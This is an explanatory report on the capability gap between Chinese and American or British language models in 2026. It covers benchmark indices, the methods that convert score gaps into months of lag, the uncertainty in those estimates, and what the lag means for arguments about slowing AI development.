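# How far Chinese language models lag behind American and British ones, and what the lead means for safety

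## What does it mean to say that Chinese models are behind?

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The most capable come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, and from Google DeepMind, a Google subsidiary based in London. Chinese companies have repeatedly released models that perform about as well as American models released some months earlier. Estimates of this lag published in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months. The size of the lag has become a political issue because people who want to slow AI development for the sake of safety and people who oppose slowing it both use it in their arguments.

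### Models, tests and the frontier

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. During training, a developer's computers adjust these numbers again and again until the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In further rounds of training the model learns to follow instructions, to work through problems in steps and to operate tools such as a web browser. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

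Developers and outside evaluators measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One benchmark may consist of graduate-level science questions, and another of bugs in real software for the model to fix. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival score, the Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100.

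The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Outsiders can mostly test only what developers release, so published comparisons nearly always concern the *public* frontier, which can be weeks or months behind the actual one. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company launched it on 7 April (the February version may have differed slightly). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* guesses that release dates hide about two months of the American lead, because American developers hold their best models back for longer than Chinese developers do.

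### Who builds the models

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Luisa Rodriguez's *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, divides Chinese developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a few start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Moonshot AI is another start-up, and the phone maker Xiaomi now makes the MiMo models. Rodriguez writes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

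The table shows one leading model from each of nine developers, with scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026. Several of these developers have since released stronger models.

| Developer | Model | Release | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | closed | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | closed | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | closed | 155.1 |
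| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | closed | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | closed | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | 152.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | open | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | open | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | closed | 148.9 |

Not every American model scored higher than the Chinese ones, since xAI's came in below all four. A statement that "China" is a certain number of months behind "the United States" compares only the best model on each side. It doesn't describe the typical company in either country, or every kind of work. As scaling01 points out, a model can match the leaders at programming and still trail them elsewhere.

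The "weights" column shows the other large difference between the two groups. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and sells access through a website or an API, a connection over which other programs send requests. Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data. Openness appeals to companies short of resources for a practical reason. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle for *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), argued that it lets Chinese developers enlist programmers around the world to test and improve their models.

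Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and American frontier models are closed, so the lag of Chinese models closely resembles the lag of open-weight models in general, as Epoch AI observes. The overlap is incomplete because Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen models closed, and OpenAI and Google have each released open-weight models weaker than their flagships. Journalists nonetheless conflate the two comparisons. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, uses Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail by three to six months as the starting point for a claim about Chinese models.

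### Points and months

One model can be behind another in score or in time. The score gap is the difference between their results on a test or index, in points or per cent. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a gap of 18 points. Seven weeks earlier, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily had reported a much smaller gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither figure shows how far behind the Chinese models were in time.

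The lag, or the leaders' lead, is the number of months between when the leaders first had an ability and when the follower did. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the lag was then 14 months.

How many months a score gap represents depends on how fast the leaders are improving, so the gap and the lag can change differently. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A model 8 points below the best score was therefore about a year behind at the older pace and a little over six months behind at the newer one. If the leaders speed up and the lag in months stays the same, the score gap widens.

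The word "behind" is also ambiguous in another way. scaling01 separates the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader scores 100 in January and gains 2 points a month, reaching 110 in June. The follower reaches 100 in June, so its backward-looking lag is five months. But it has less computing power and needs another nine months to reach 110, so its forward-looking lag in June is nine months.

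If both sides improve at a steady rate, the arithmetic is short:

- backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the leader's gain per month (10 ÷ 2 = 5 months)
- forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the follower's gain per month (10 ÷ 1.11 = 9 months)

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when both sides improve equally fast. By March, the leader in the example has reached 128, and the follower has reached the leader's June level, so the follower's backward-looking lag has grown from five months to nine. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of what the backward-looking lag will be when the follower reaches the leader's current level. If the forward-looking lag is larger, the follower is falling further behind, even if it sets a new record with every release.

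Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American public frontier by scaling01's backward-looking estimate. Looking forward, scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and found that they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. The separate trends of Moonshot AI and Z.ai gave an earlier date, the end of December 2026, just under nine months after the launch. These forecasts rely on estimated scores for both models and assume that past trends will continue. A backward-looking lag doesn't require that assumption, which is one reason analysts who quote a single number of months usually mean this kind. Below, "lag" means the backward-looking kind.

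### Why British models are in the comparison

Most accounts compare China with the United States alone. Britain comes into the comparison because of one company. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which kept its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, Alphabet. Its Gemini models can be classified as British, American or both, and Epoch AI has not always classified them the same way.

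In the data behind its estimate of the pace of progress, Epoch AI assigns DeepMind's older models, Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022), to the United Kingdom alone, and Gemini 3 Pro, which then had the highest score, to both the United Kingdom and the United States. Epoch AI's page about the Chinese lag says that every model at the frontier since 2023 "has been developed in the United States", but the accompanying data again list Google DeepMind under both countries. The statement matches the data only if a model assigned to both countries counts as American. By mid-2026 Epoch AI had dropped the British label from its list and entered Google DeepMind under the United States.

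Whether Gemini counts as American hardly changes the lag. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.4 on the mid-2026 version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December with 153.8. When Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came out in May 2026 with a score of 153.2, it was six months behind the first American model to score that high if Gemini counts as American, and a little over five months behind if it does not. The difference is even smaller for an earlier Gemini record. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later.

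By June 2026 Google DeepMind was no longer at the frontier against which Chinese models are measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about six points below the best American models and two above the best Chinese one. In July scaling01 found Google behind the Chinese leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, though by late November Tom's Hardware put it ahead of them again. Not counting Google DeepMind as American would therefore leave the American frontier of that summer unchanged, but it would affect whether Britain has its own developer in the leading group.

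Without Google DeepMind, Britain would have no model near the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, the next-best British model is Stable Beluga 2, released by the London company Stability AI in July 2023. It scored 116.6, about nine points below GPT-4, which was already four months old. The rest of Europe also trails. The French developer Mistral AI scored 134.9 with a model released in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 stood at 146.8. In practice, "American and British models" therefore means models from American companies and Google DeepMind.

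### Why the number matters for safety

A leader may be willing to slow down only by as much as it leads. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, took a lead of six to nine months as a reason not to delay, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts". It is less clear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it should be, and none of them had a definite answer. The choice of lag matters here too. If the leader in the invented example stopped all work in June, the follower would need nine months to catch up,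 not five. That assumes the follower keeps its pace without newer models to learn from, but ChinaTalk has published an argument that Chinese developers would slow down.

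## How is a difference in test scores turned into months?

To express a lag in months, an evaluator first chooses a set of benchmarks and either runs the models on them or collects published results. The evaluator then uses a statistical method to combine each model's results into one score, plots the leading models' scores against their release dates, and looks for the date when the leaders reached the follower's score. Some of the choices in this process change the estimated lag by several months.

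Two organisations, Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have described their procedures in enough detail to follow. CAISI is a government evaluator within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Choosing and running the tests

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks from five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks before it had the results. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models in total to place DeepSeek V4 Pro on a curve with older models.

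The way an evaluator runs a model affects its score. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about as long as a short word, and on long tasks a model with more tokens to use can try more things. CAISI therefore set a budget of 1 million tokens (weighted by type) for its hardest hacking and programming tests, and half that for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It also gave the models the same scaffold, the program through which a model operates tools. It ran DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers it chose itself, and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that this set-up had not weakened the model. The wording of the instructions can also affect scores. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

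### CAISI's scale

An average of percentages would be a poor overall score, because some tests are much harder than others and not every model has taken every test. CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The models are the students, and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

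p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The probability rises towards 100 per cent as ability climbs above difficulty, and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures, so a task counts as hard if only able models solve it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task only by its difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

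In the fit, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. If only the nine main benchmarks counted, the single test of abstract reasoning would carry a fifth of the total weight, and each of the three mathematics tests would carry a fifteenth. CAISI had V4 Pro's results for only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark, so it also used IRT to estimate a score of 32 per cent for the whole set.

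CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 points stand for ten times the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings use the same convention. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the conversion is

ratio of odds = 10^(score gap ÷ 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

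The fourteenfold difference applies to single tasks and looks smaller on a whole benchmark, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. GPT-5.5, with fourteen times the odds on each task, would average 80 per cent, which is only four times the odds overall. Real results look similar. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent, a difference of about four and a half times the odds. One set of competition mathematics hardly separates the two models, as both scored 96 per cent.

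### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI is based on a similar idea, but whereas CAISI runs its own tests, Epoch AI combines its own test results with those from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only their best results, and Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to reduce that bias. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks.

The unit of the index is a whole benchmark, and each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty:

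expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and models soon reach the top. Scores rise more gradually on a shallow benchmark, so it can compare a wider range of models. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for a designer with 1,000 questions to write. If the questions are similar in difficulty, the benchmark measures ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. Mixing difficulties widens that range but adds noise at each level.

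The range matters because benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so the oldest and newest models rarely have useful results on the same test. The index connects them through models in between. If one model has taken an old test and an intermediate one, and another has taken the same intermediate test and a new one, their combined results show how much harder the new test is than the old one. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, this allows comparisons between models with no benchmark in common. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

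Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch noted that five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. At that rate, a model eight points ahead could manage tasks about three times as long.

Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, which can change the scores of older models. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a difference of around seven points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, those two models are three points apart. A gap in points can therefore be interpreted only within one edition of the index.

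A single number also leaves out differences between kinds of ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index without putting everything on one scale and found four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (acting with tools over many steps), and an older kind of question answering. A model could lag by a different amount on each.

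### Two ways from points to months

Once the scores exist, an analyst can look up when the frontier first reached the follower's score. Alternatively, the analyst can divide today's score gap by the frontier's yearly rise. The two methods agree if the frontier rises in a straight line. In reality it rises at each release. These are the models that set new records from mid-2025 to April 2026, in the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index:

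| Release | Record-setting model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
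| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and scored 149.2. GPT-5 was the first model to pass that level, on 7 August 2025, so the look-up method gives a lag of eight and a half months. CAISI used its own tests, also matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, and put the lag at about eight months.

Dividing the gap in scores by the frontier's yearly rise gives a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. V4 Pro scored 12.5 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which gives a lag of 12.5 ÷ 14 = 0.89 years, or nearly eleven months.

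A third analyst might use the trend line that Epoch AI fitted through the records. The line reached 149.2 in the middle of July 2025, which makes the lag a little over nine months. Most of the difference between nine months and eleven comes from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about a point and a half above the line. Division compares the follower with the leader's latest release, so an unusually strong release lengthens the lag at once. The latest release doesn't affect the lag found by looking up a date, which depends only on when the frontier passed the follower's level.

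### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, a gain of eight points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI compared the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the best model of all was not significantly better, and counted the days since. It judged significance with the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty. A computer draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with some scores repeated and others left out, then recalculates the whole index, and does this many times. If the open-weight model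 beat an earlier record-holder in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up with that model.

That standard is generous, since an open-weight model could score lower than the record-holder in 940 of 1,000 recalculations and still count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the record-holder's, the average lag grew from four months to six. Rounding in the two published averages could account for most of the remaining discrepancy. For instance, a gap of 7.5 points would equal 6.4 months, which rounds to six.

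The 5 per cent rule prevents a difference of a tenth of a point, which is far smaller than the error in the scores, from adding months to the lag. But it also makes the lag shorter when the scores are noisier. If Epoch AI collected more results and its estimates became more precise, fewer followers that are really behind would pass as level, and the measured lag would tend to grow even though no model had changed. Four months is best read as a lower estimate of the time gap, and six as the figure comparable with most other look-ups. The mismatch was already present in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, which gave the lag as three months and the gap as around seven points.

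### Releases come in steps

A follower's lag changes over time even when nobody revises the scores. Between releases it grows by a day each day, because the follower's best model stays the same while the date when the leaders' curve reached that level gets further away. A new release then cuts the lag suddenly. For example, a follower that is five months behind on release day and takes three months to set its next record is eight months behind just before that record. Its average lag over those three months is six and a half months. Epoch AI's day-by-day average includes this waiting time, while a comparison made on release day leaves it out and would give a lag of five months.

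Uneven progress at the frontier also distorts the lag in months. On 6 April 2026 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, with 149.4 points. The frontier had passed that score with GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lag was eight months. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 150.9, above GPT-5 and just above GPT-5 Pro. The first American model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag fell to about four and a half months. At the usual pace, a gain of 1.5 points equals little more than one month of progress, but this one cut the lag by nearly three and a half months because the frontier had hardly moved between August and November 2025.

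Even the look-up can be read as giving two different lags here. GLM-5.1 came out four and a half months after the first model it failed to match, but six months after GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder it beat.

Trend lines smooth out these jumps. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI selected the models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, and fitted a separate straight line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, so it doesn't depend on which country released a model most recently. This method assumes that both countries progress at a steady rate. If one line is steeper than the other, the lag changes with the date on which one measures it.

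### How uncertain are the months?

Errors in the scores carry over into the dates and are sometimes magnified. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about six months of progress, which is as long as many estimates of the whole Chinese lag. By September 2026 the interval had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1, which still covers more than three months of progress.

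The September data give an interval from 147.5 to 151.2 for V4 Pro's score. If we treat the American scores as exact, V4 Pro matches o3-pro at the bottom of that interval and is ten and a half months behind. At the top, it has passed GPT-5 Pro and is just over five months behind. The best estimate is eight and a half months, but publishing a lag to one decimal place, such as "8.5 months", suggests more precision than the scores can support. Averages over many models and dates are steadier because some of these errors cancel out.

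Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress gives a lag in time, but that rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at about 15 points a year since April 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18. A gap of eight points is about seven and a half months at 13 points a year and a little over five months at 18.

CAISI's scores look more precise. Its 95 per cent intervals for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the 460-point gap could be anything from about 420 to 500, and the odds ratio between 11 and 18. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, so the American frontier must have gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks. These intervals allow for chance in the results of the tests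 CAISI ran, but not for the different score V4 Pro might have had on other tests.

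## How far behind are Chinese models overall?

In December 2026, the best Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best models released by American companies, including Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months, then adds two more to account for unreleased American models.

These two figures are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months and notes that most other estimates are close to it. 80,000 Hours refers to "dozens of AI tests", which sounds like Epoch AI's index of 41 benchmarks. CAISI provides a partial check because it runs its own tests. In July it found that the best Chinese model it had tested was about six months behind.

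Some other published figures don't measure the current overall lag. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, but that is a projection of what could happen with tighter chip controls and less distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models). The same article, crediting Epoch AI, describes a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry used a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity, so the result is not an estimate of the overall lag.

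The smallest figures are percentage gaps in scores, which nobody has converted into months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 has a headline figure of 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measured 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported about 3 per cent in October.

| Who | Published | Models compared | Measure | Result |
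|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data since 2023 | best Chinese and best American | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and four American models | 19 benchmarks | behind on almost all; no lag in months |
| CAISI | December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking and American models | 8 benchmarks | behind; no lag in months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | combined score | about 8 months |
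| Epoch AI (2026) | May 2026 | best open-weight and best closed | ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American frontier | combined score | level with GPT-5.2, six months older |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | estimated from benchmarks | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | July 2026 | Chinese and American models | per cent | 6% in June |
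| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | open-weight models and frontier | months | 3 to 6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | top Chinese and American models | per cent | about 3% |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed frontier | hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | index points | 47 against 65 |
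| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | best Chinese and best American | dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | best Chinese and best American | Epoch AI's average and other estimates | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | 2026 | Chinese and American models | per cent | 2.7% |

The table's estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the lag fell from eight months in May to about five in July and rose again by December. Only estimates made with the same measure can show whether China is catching up.

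### Epoch AI's scores since 2023

Epoch AI's index goes back furthest. The lag was largest at the start, when Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. It has since averaged about half that, but some of the fall comes from faster progress by the leaders. The top scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so a developer that stayed nine points behind throughout would have nearly halved its lag in months without getting any closer in ability.

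DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, persuaded many people that China had caught up. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, and according to 80,000 Hours, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. R1 scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1, then five weeks old, scored about three points more, while o1-mini, then four months old, scored less. R1 therefore trailed the frontier by a very short time.

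The next table applies the same comparison to eight Chinese releases. The shorter lag is measured from the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese one, and the longer lag from the last American record-holder that the Chinese model beat. The 2025 scores for Chinese models come from Epoch AI's December 2025 data and the others from its 2026 data, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

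| Chinese model | Developer | Release | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 1 to 4 |
| R1, updated | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 | 5 to 8½ |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | about 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 4½ to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8½ to 10½ |
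| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.2 | 6 to 7½ |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 to 8 |

The four models released in 2026 were on average about two months further behind than the four released in 2025. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of models affects the result, since V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model when it came out. But the scores don't support the idea that Chinese developers steadily closed the gap after R1.

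Chinese models lost the most ground in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model scored 145.3 points in July, about two points below the best American model. Later Chinese models did not improve on that: Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6 in December. Over the same months the best American score rose to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly nine points. At the end of the year, the best Chinese score was still below what OpenAI's o3 had reached eight and a half months earlier.

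The spring releases ended the standstill. Chinese scores rose from 145 in December to 153 in May, more than the frontier usually gains in half a year. American companies also kept releasing stronger models, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was still about half a year behind.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. That gap moved in the same direction between October 2025 and May 2026, but only by one month and one point. Noise in the scores could easily cause a change that small, so the safest reading is that the open-weight lag held steady.

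An independent analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight with private questions and nine with public ones. The estimated lag was eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. Both sets showed essentially the same trend, with the smallest gap in January 2025. Since the two sets have no benchmark in common, a flaw in one or two popular tests is unlikely to explain the pattern.

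### CAISI's four evaluations

CAISI's first two reports don't estimate the lag in months. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, summed up the result as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." By then, however, DeepSeek no longer had China's best model. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's July release scored three and a half points higher than any model DeepSeek had released, so testing only DeepSeek's models made China look weaker than it was.

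The second report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its scores give a rough lower limit for the lag, because it did worse than older American models. It scored below GPT-5, which was then three months old, on seven of eight benchmarks, all except a set of competition mathematics problems. It also scored below Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old, on the software engineering benchmark and both hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's scores imply a lag of about seven months for the same model, which is compatible with both results.

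CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, and added that the best Chinese models had tended to trail by roughly that much. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out six months after GPT-5.2, so its lag by release date was two months shorter than the one CAISI gave for V4 Pro.

It is doubtful that Chinese models gained two months between April and June. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on seven benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, and their scores differed by about two percentage points at most on each. On PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and V4 Pro 44. GLM-5.2 did better mainly at hacking, where it solved 39 per cent of one set of challenges, against an estimated 32 per cent for V4 Pro.

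CAISI also changed which tests it used. Its evaluation of V4 Pro gave heavy weight to ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4 Pro solved 46 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent. Its results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test, so any similar weakness in that model could not lower its score. CAISI's series is therefore at least as consistent with a lag that stayed between six and eight months as with one that narrowed.

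CAISI's evaluations also go out of date quickly. By the time CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, Moonshot AI had announced a stronger model.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of parity

That model was Kimi K3, and its release on 16 July revived the claim that China had caught up. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American politicians and AI companies had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, placed Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest model, in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less.

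Moonshot AI's own results were nearly as good. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company had published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 had come out in June, so anyone who relied on this index alone would have put the lag at a few weeks.

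Analysts who weighed a wider range of evidence estimated longer lags. scaling01 put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed six, because he expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks. He thought the lag had shortened, but added that the field now makes more progress in a month than it used to. Even on the more generous of these estimates, Kimi K3 was no closer to the frontier than R1 had been a year and a half earlier.

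Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company at first gave access only to selected security partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the model scored 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.

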